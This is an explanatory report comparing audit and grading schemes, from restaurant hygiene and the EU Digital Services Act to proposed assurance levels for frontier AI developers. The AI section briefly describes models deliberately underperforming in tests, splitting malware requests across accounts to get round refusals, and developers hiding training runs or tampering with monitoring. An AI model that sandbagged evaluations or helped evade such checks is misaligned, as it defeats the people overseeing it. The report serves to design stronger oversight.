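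Thresholds cause a different distortion. Suppose 90 points earn an A and an inspector has counted 89. Overlooking one small fault avoids an argument and pleases the owner, so scores tend to bunch just above the threshold. The Gujarat auditors similarly reported pollution readings just within the legal limit, and re-checks showed that those readings were false. Bunching alone is weaker evidence of false reporting, because a business may also aim for the threshold and stop improving once it gets there. A second inspection is needed to tell which has happened.

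This is one reason Ho wants authorities to publish detailed inspection data. Outsiders could use individual scores and inspectors' identities to find out whether some inspectors are consistently lenient or whether scores bunch at a threshold, which they can't learn from letter grades alone.

Businesses can also choose whether to show a grade. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that after Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene cards in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. The weaker A restaurants and the stronger B restaurants tended to publish, while some of the best did not, so a customer who saw no grade could not tell an excellent kitchen from a bad one. This contradicts the theory that the best restaurants will publish first, then the next best, until customers take a missing grade as a sign of poor hygiene. The researchers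 think the best restaurants were showing that they had no need to advertise their hygiene.

Where and how grades are shown also affects how people respond to them. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores where people were already choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second. These results support showing readers serious failures plainly, but they concern customers' intentions and repeat warnings, not illness.

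### One word for a school

Until September 2024, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, gave each state school a single overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. A school that did well in most respects could still receive the lowest grade because of one serious weakness, and a parent who knew only the grade could not tell what was wrong.

The government then abolished the overall grade for state schools as too crude a summary, and kept separate grades for areas such as teaching and leadership. Unions had also long objected to the pressure that a one-word grade could put on staff, and in 2023 a coroner found that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to the suicide of a head teacher.

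The withdrawal was a political decision rather than an experiment, so it does not show that parents choose better schools when they see several grades. But it shows that a summary can be too simple for the people who depend on it, even after years of use. The ICO's separate ratings avoid part of this problem, but only for readers who can see them.

### Experiments in an industry with few companies

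There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them. Suppose there are six, and a regulator picks three at random for a new kind of audit. Even if those three all did better than the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The best possible result would therefore only just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and any weaker result would miss it.

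Comparing companies before and after a reform is easier, but a major security incident or a new law around the time of the first audits could distort the comparison, as salmonella did for restaurant grades in Los Angeles. Researchers there could at least compare Los Angeles with neighbouring areas that had no grades. If all the leading developers join an audit scheme together, there will be no similar comparison group.

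The harm that people most want to prevent may also be too rare to study statistically. Even in an entire state's hospital records, a handful of outbreaks accounted for the vast majority of admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that better-designed studies could not reliably detect even a substantial benefit. Five years without a disaster at six AI companies would be very weak evidence of whether their auditors were effective.

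Re-checking is more promising, because the researcher can sample pieces of work instead of companies. One developer may produce hundreds of test results, access logs and release decisions in a year. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first auditor's checks without warning and record how often the two disagree. Regulators could also change who pays, or how often work is re-checked, from one batch to the next, much as some Gujarat audit firms worked under two sets of rules. The results would apply only to the companies and auditors involved, but the industry is so small that those might be most of them.

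Re-checks pose practical difficulties. Auditors who know that some of their work will be re-checked may become more careful with all of it, as seems to have happened in Gujarat. That is good for safety but makes the two groups harder to compare. The company would also have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first team examined. Finally, two experts can honestly disagree about whether a safety committee took a warning seriously, while two engineers using the same instruments should get similar readings from a chimney. Re-checks will therefore work best for facts, such as whether a test was run or a release was approved.

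A small market may also change how auditors behave. Duflo and colleagues note that when there are few audit firms, each has a valuable reputation to protect, which can encourage good work even when clients choose their auditors. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight by a regulator. When there are also few clients, losing one would hurt an auditor more than it would have hurt a firm in Gujarat with dozens of plants to choose from, so it matters a great deal who can dismiss the auditor.

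## Compulsory yearly audits of online platforms and hiring software

Two laws already require technology companies to have an outside audit every year and publish the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the biggest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Under both laws, the companies hire their own private auditors, an arrangement that led to many false pollution readings in Gujarat.

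### Who needs an audit in Europe, and who can do it

Article 37 of the DSA applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. These services must undergo and pay for an audit at least once a year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The audit covers duties ranging from answering people who report illegal posts to keeping a public archive of advertisements. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to public health, civic debate and fundamental rights.

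The law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the auditor to have no conflicts of interest with the platform. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the year before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for a year afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. It can do these audits for the same company for up to ten years in a row, whereas the High Court of Gujarat allowed three. This limit does not prevent an unhappy client from dropping its auditor after one year.

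DSA auditors have better access than private auditors usually get. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), require a platform to give auditors access to its data, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises without undue delay.

### How the opinions combine

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied, and "negative" means it did not. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion. The auditor needs reasonable assurance, roughly as accountants use the term, for all three conclusions, so every audit must have the same depth and only the platform's compliance is graded.

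The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if even one conclusion is negative. A platform with 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one would have about a 95% chance of a negative overall opinion if the failures were independent. Real failures probably cluster in badly run companies, so the true figure would be lower, but a large platform will still find it hard to avoid a negative opinion. The rule keeps one serious failure from being hidden in an average, but it gives a platform with one failure the same overall opinion as a platform with 30.

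If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to provisions quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation but must give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The audit report must be public within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

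The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual turnover (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). The Commission must first establish for itself that the company broke the law, so a negative audit opinion does not by itself trigger a fine.

### The results of the first two rounds

The accounting firm KPMG does some of these audits and compiles the results of all of them. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), with the percentages for overall opinions converted to numbers of services.

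| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms, because nearly every platform received the same one. The exceptions in 2025 were the pornography site Stripchat, which received a positive opinion, and Snapchat, which received a positive opinion with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

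The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, and they suggest that compliance improved. But the percentages exclude obligations that auditors declined to judge, and the 2025 figures include four services audited under the DSA for the first time. Results also got worse for some obligations, such as the duty to tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content, where negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43%.

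Wikipedia's results changed the most. It was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024, and it had the highest share of them in 2025. KPMG's counting method may partly explain this, because Wikipedia's 2025 auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article.

The 2025 results also vary with the kind of duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
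|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind a risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Tell people what was decided about content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company kept a document or sent a notice, and the results for these duties include both a high pass rate and a high failure rate. On systemic risks, the most common conclusion was "positive with comments" and few platforms failed, probably more because the duty is vague than because platforms control the risks well.

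### Obligations the auditors would not judge

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on systemic risks and on protecting minors. KPMG left out six of TikTok's obligations. The Commission was already investigating these subjects, and the auditors said it might have important evidence they had not seen.

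Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that all three firms belong to. He suspects the firms also worry about legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation. EY itself said that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. The Commission's rules partly support the auditors, because they allow an auditor not to reach a conclusion if it explains why it could not. But the same rules require more testing when outside information gives an auditor reasonable doubts, and Holznagel argues that an official investigation should count as such information. An auditor could report what it found and add that the Commission may know more.

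By the third round, in late 2026, the practice of leaving subjects out of audits was well established. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), KPMG declined to assess TikTok's handling of risks to minors, its transparency or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left seven subjects out of its audit of the online marketplace Shein, saying that information about the Commission's proceedings was confidential. Readers therefore learn little from these audits about the subjects that most concern the regulator.

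### X replaces its auditor

The Commission had been investigating X (formerly Twitter) since December 2023, but FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, still judged the duties under investigation. It gave X the only negative conclusions on systemic risks.

FTI found basic gaps in how X assessed risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but could not produce it. X also has a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a way to reduce harm, but FTI expected it to also consider the harm the remaining posts might do.

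X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It said that the law was still unclear, that the Commission was investigating and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, another member of the European Contact Group, and BDO reached no conclusion on duties under investigation.

As Albert acknowledges, the law does not require a company to keep its auditor, and other EU rules force companies to change auditors periodically. X may have had other reasons, but it replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to say less. The law's independence rules did not prevent this.

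According to KPMG, BDO reached no negative conclusions about X in 2025 but still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Under the Commission's rules, a negative overall opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

A change of auditor does not always favour the company. AliExpress, an online marketplace, also switched, from KPMG in the first round to FTI by 2026. AliExpress had rated its own risk of fraud as "very low". According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal, dangerous and apparently fake goods worked well enough.

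### Whether the Commission acts on negative opinions

The Commission has mostly acted before the auditors reported. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for breaches of transparency duties that it had been investigating since 2023. FTI's audit came out almost a year after that investigation began, so the audit cannot have prompted it.

KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information from the Commission to platforms and links them to 15 investigations. By January 2026, the investigations had produced five sets of preliminary findings, two binding commitments from platforms and the fine against X. KPMG does not attribute any of the investigations to an audit. The Commission can take audit results into account and may do so privately, but there is no public sign that a negative audit opinion has started an investigation.

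Enforcement sped up in 2026. The Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million by the time the third round of reports appeared. In November, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA (European Commission, 2026). *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) describes preliminary findings against the marketplace Temu over its checks on unsafe products. Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, about a year and a half after its designation.

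A negative opinion does not necessarily change a company's behaviour either. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

### Auditing companies against their own definitions

Holznagel also criticises the criteria that auditors used in the first round. The DSA uses many words such as "timely" and "frequently", and he expected auditors to explain what each one required. He found that EY's audit of Facebook instead used the text of the law as the criterion, sometimes with "management's definition" next to it. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocked the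 user for 24 hours.

EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The Commission's rules may have encouraged this approach, because they require auditors to define criteria "on the basis of" information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel argues that auditors should rely on the company for measurements under this rule, but not for the meaning of the law. Otherwise, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own interpretation of the law.

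His example is the rule that large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice of this feed, so users had to keep choosing it. EY did not mention the problem. It had never said that the choice had to be effective, so it had no criterion that Facebook could fail.

The auditors tested little, as far as the reports show. For one duty, EY describes inspecting a single submission to confirm that Facebook sent a receipt. In their first reports, EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", in EY's words, although these systems decide what users see. By KPMG's count, negative conclusions about recommender systems fell to zero in 2025, but the articles in that count only require platforms to explain the systems and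 offer a feed without profiling, so a platform can comply even if its feed does harm.

KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risks to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles 34 and 35 and calls for more guidance. It also reports that auditors often found the platforms' internal controls too weak to rely on and had to test compliance directly. Interpreting the law also carries legal risk, as even the ICO failed to persuade a tribunal of its reading of transparency law in the Experian case. But an auditor who lets a company define its own duties settles the legal question in the company's favour. FTI avoided this by using readability tests to judge whether X's terms were written in plain language and publishing the benchmark.

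The Commission has since clarified one criterion in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. It told platforms to turn off location tracking, microphones and cameras by default for minors, and not to rely on users to state their own age. The guidelines are not binding, but most companies compared their practices with them in their 2026 risk assessments. The Commission is also evaluating the DSA as a whole and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

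### Bias audits in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has much narrower criteria. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have had to have those tools independently audited each year for race and gender bias. They must also post the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish the 0.70 ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

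Auditors still have discretion under the formula. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, points out that the city lets auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the report discloses the omission.

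### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that only those 18 employers had complied. That claim is too strong, because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers have broad discretion to judge whether theirs do. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. The Cornell paper's title uses "null compliance" to mean that outsiders cannot tell which of these is true.

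Even the published reports were hard to find. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account from one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use them. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. Three firms had produced over half of the reports, according to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits.

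### The state checks the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

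The state auditors rechecked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential breaches, according to AI Audits USA. Without the second check, the city's figure would have looked like evidence of good compliance.

The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, so complaints are a poor substitute for inspections. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

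### The two laws compared

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services that the Commission designates by name | Employers, which first judge for themselves whether their software counts |
| Criteria | Dozens of duties, many of them open to interpretation | Selection rates by race and sex |
| Published grade | One of three conclusions on each duty, and an overall opinion | The ratios, with no grade or pass mark |
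| Follow-up | A response to recommendations within a month, and another audit the next year | Another audit the next year, with no duty to reduce the bias |
| Penalty | Up to 6% of global turnover | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones |

Under the American law, each day's use of an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer over half a million dollars. But the city has to discover the tool before it can penalize the employer, whereas the Commission has a list of the services that need an audit and will notice if an audit is missing.

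New York could fix much of this by requiring every large employer, including those that think the law does not apply to them, to state each year whether it uses hiring software. Inspectors could then check a sample of those that say they don't. European auditors already know which companies to examine, but they need clearer criteria. A company there that dislikes its auditor's findings can also still look for another auditor.

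## Proposed assurance levels for audits of frontier AI developers

The Digital Services Act requires every audit to reach the same depth. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) propose several depths for frontier AI audits, because a three-week check of one model and a permanent team of inspectors with access to the whole company could both be called audits. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade the depth of the audit, not the company's controls.

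The scheme is for developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of the technology, and harms that develop as people use it, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with developers' own policies and found that the policies fully covered only information security. An auditor who checked a company only against its own policy would therefore miss much of the list, so they want auditors to use laws and industry best practice as well. They admit that there are no agreed criteria yet that are detailed enough for these audits. EY's audit of Facebook lacked similar criteria and used the company's own definitions instead.

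### Four ways to misjudge a company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company as a whole. They describe four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a company from one part of it.

The first is portfolio blindness, which means examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor might find that the public chatbot is well protected and never learn that one large customer has a version with fewer safeguards.

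Configuration drift happens when the company changes the software around a model. Suppose an auditor concludes that a chatbot cannot do much damage, and a week later the company lets it run code and browse the web. The auditor's conclusion no longer applies to the product, even though the model is the same.

Components that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. A model may refuse to write a piece of malware but help with each harmless-looking component when a user spreads the requests over several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this technique, and people have since used it in practice. An auditor who tests a dangerous model without its controls will overstate the risk if those controls are strong enough to keep the risk low.

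The last error is to assume that a company protects its secrets because its product is secure. Thieves who copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a poorly guarded training server can run the model without the filters that the auditor assessed. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have already had research stolen.

The argument is convincing, and it fits the Irish audit of Facebook, where an accurate check on app permissions could not reveal the danger in the default settings. But judging a whole company is a large task, because auditors need evidence about its models and the software around them, its decision-making, and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because training a large model takes many chips, so a company that cannot account for its chips may have a model the auditor has never seen.

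### The four levels

The costs and dates below are estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters switched off | A partial view inside the main systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use | A full view of every model, training data, detailed logs | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, with weights and settings open to inspection |
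| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, written statements, key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision, and relevant internal messages | Full access for several separate teams, and inspections at short notice |
| Who audits | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, supervised by an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
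| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, read the documents the company provides and interview key staff. They would typically conclude that in three weeks "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They would probably notice if the model wrote working attack code under standard tests, or if the company could not produce a document that its policy requires, as happened when FTI asked X for one of its risk assessments. They would miss abilities that appear only with skilled prompting, and anything the company deliberately hid.

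In the safety committee example, AAL-1 auditors could establish that the committee exists and who sits on it, but would largely have to take managers' word for what it did. Brundage and colleagues accept that in some fields such a check would not count as an audit. They consider METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to have done one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report.

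AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, attack the safeguards for longer and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. They also use statistical fingerprints to check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They read release checklists and minutes, then ask staff in different departments whether those records match what happens in practice. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

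An AAL-2 audit should uncover carelessness, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas the auditors sample. It can still miss a secret training run, a sophisticated fraud or problems outside those areas, because the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues equate this level with what accountants call reasonable assurance, which is somewhat stronger than the word "moderate" suggests.

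From AAL-3 upwards, auditors also have to consider that the company might be lying. They monitor its models and computing use automatically and review major decisions as managers make them, so they would see the safety committee's vote as it happens rather than read about it months later. They might conclude, for example, that the company's computing records reveal no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Auditors at this level should catch most concealment, but not a company that tampers with the monitoring equipment or colludes with others to fool them.

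AAL-4 draws on arms control. The auditors assume that a rich and determined company will cheat whenever it can. Chips produce signed records of what they are running, and auditors destroy a few chips to look for tampering. Separate teams repeat each other's work, inspectors arrive unannounced and whistleblowers can earn rewards. With these measures, the auditors might confirm that the company is keeping to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks. Only an entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, should defeat the checks. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China, where neither side would accept much weaker assurance.

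They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These might be companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the best available. They leave open which developers should be audited at the two highest levels.

Audits may not fit neatly into one level, because each level combines a duration, a depth of access, a set of methods and a degree of independence. For example, a non-profit might get full access to a model but have only three weeks and be paid by the developer. Its access would fit AAL-3, but its timetable would fit AAL-1. A cautious reader should judge such an audit by its weakest element. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions preliminary sketches and want more rigorous definitions, perhaps from an official body that would also inspect the auditors.

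### When a high level looks like a good result

Readers may mistake a high assurance level for a good result. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose a standard public summary with separate entries for the scope, assurance level and conclusion. The company could write the summary itself, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair.

This would help anyone who reads the summary. But Brundage and colleagues also hope that governments will require a particular level before buying AI for sensitive uses, and that insurers will offer better terms to customers who choose audited models. Companies that reach the required level will then want to advertise it. It would be safer to bar them from quoting the level without the conclusion, and to drop the adjectives and keep only the numbers.

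### When a finding expires

The ICO normally returns after about six months, and the largest European platforms have an audit every year. Brundage and colleagues think AI systems change too quickly for audits on fixed dates to be enough. They propose that every certificate list its validity conditions, the facts that must remain true for the finding to hold. These might include the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. The auditor would also define which changes are material, or large enough to require another review. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had completed that review.

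An auditor might find that a model cannot reliably help with cyberattacks, provided it cannot run code. If the company later lets the model run code, the finding lapses that day, even if the next full audit is ten months away. Information security and aviation already have milder versions of this rule. An airline or manufacturer that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

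Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check each part of the company as often as it tends to change:

| What the auditor checks | How it changes | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, general security, response to incidents | Slowly | Once or twice a year, in depth |
| Training runs, releases and incidents | In distinct steps | When each one happens |
| The model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it | Constantly | All the time, with automatic alerts |

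This is a clear improvement on an annual visit, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how big a change must be to make a certificate lapse. They caution auditors against overreacting to small changes. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse so often that customers ignore the warnings, and if it is too high, outdated findings will remain in force.

It is also unclear who would notice a change. Under the proposal, companies are expected to tell auditors about planned changes, which gives a company some control over when its certificate lapses. Auditors may be able to detect altered weights from outside by using fingerprints, but there has been little research on detecting a new filter or new hidden instructions. AAL-1 auditors have the least chance of finding out about a change, even though their findings go out of date fastest.

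### Reviews of whether a company keeps its promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) considers the narrower task of checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework, leaving aside whether the framework is good enough. Twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to outside reviews.

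Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six choices and suggest three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public statements, organisation charts and the like | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations and technical systems |
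| Test | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key outsiders | The summary, with detailed results for key outsiders |
| Effect of a failure | No delay to anything | Delays to certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delays to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
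| Timing | As the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would keep costs down, and the board might learn something useful from it. But it should give outsiders no confidence, because a company would make the same announcement whether it passed or failed.

The more demanding packages turn each promise into controls that a reviewer can check. For the safety committee, the controls might be that it meets before every release, records its decision and can block the launch. Some promises are too vague for this. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the company could never break. They suggest replacing such wording with a commitment to consult experts under stated conditions, and asking reviewers to list the promises they could not test. That list would be worth publishing even without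 a verdict on compliance.

The paper finds that no single kind of firm has all the skills an audit needs. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have very limited expertise in frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have that expertise but little experience of compliance reviews or protecting secrets. Pairing the two makes sense, although it can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. Law firms can offer legal privilege, which may encourage a company to be frank but could also help it keep bad findings private.

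Homewood and colleagues also credit the Big Four with a strong reputation and cite research suggesting that collusion and fraud are less likely with them. However, PwC gave Facebook a favourable opinion covering the period of the Cambridge Analytica leak, and the other three firms declined to judge compliance with some of the most contested duties under the Digital Services Act. None of this was fraud, but hiring a Big Four firm did not ensure that the auditors dealt with the hardest questions.

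Employees may also keep quiet. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything or want to protect a launch that would make their shares more valuable. Homewood and colleagues recommend confidential interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, which gives some reason to expect these measures to work.

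The minimalist package would fall short even of AAL-1, because it includes no model testing. The comprehensive package draws on much the same evidence as AAL-2, though for a narrower purpose. Its most useful addition is the row on failure, which covers what a company must do about an adverse finding. An assurance level indicates only how much to trust that finding. The Department for Education was still completing actions five years after its audit, so a rule that delays a release until the company has fixed the problem could matter more than another month of testing.

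### Grades from the outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI developers without requiring their consent. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and weights of their own choosing, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

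| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

This avoids two weaknesses of the ICO's voluntary programmes by naming the companies and covering those that would rather not take part, such as xAI and DeepSeek, which did not return the survey. Because the indicators stay largely the same between editions, readers can follow changes over time. For instance, OpenAI fell from C+ to C after the previous edition, while Meta rose from D to D+.

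However, the experts saw only what companies published or chose to tell them, so a low grade can mean either that a company has poor safeguards or that it has not disclosed good ones. The institute has a reason to penalise secrecy, since outsiders cannot rely on safeguards they know nothing about, but a customer choosing between two products would want to know which explanation applies. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or is the average of an A and an F.

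The overall grade also covers much more than safety controls, including military work, support for an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether the company took part in the institute's own survey. These are weak evidence of whether a company's safety committee does its job, though they may be reasonable things to want from a company. The grades for each area are more useful for judging the committee, as xAI's F overall and D for its safety framework suggest.

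In its index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached a danger line. A compliance review could easily miss this, because a reviewer who checks a company only against its current framework will find no breach if the company removed the promise before it had to keep it. To catch such changes, a reviewer needs to compare each framework with the previous version, which anyone can do from public documents.

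Without more access to internal information, the index would not reach AAL-1. It works better for deciding where auditors should look first, much as the ICO uses complaints and press reports to choose whom to audit.

### Did level 2 arrive on time?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by early to mid-2026 if somebody invested in standard methods and ways to protect companies' secrets. They did not predict that a developer would undergo such an audit.

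By the summer there was little public sign of an AAL-2 audit. In its July report, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, recommended an independent audit to Google DeepMind and told Meta to set up a way of auditing its framework. It found that the leading American companies' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". The institute was not looking specifically for AAL-2 audits, and a company could have had one privately.

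The field does not seem to have met the condition about standard methods either, since Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard. A willing company and a good team might still have managed an AAL-2 audit by devising methods during the audit. But the AAL-2 date looks too optimistic as a forecast of when the field would be ready, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 now look doubtful too.

### Who would pay, and who would do the work

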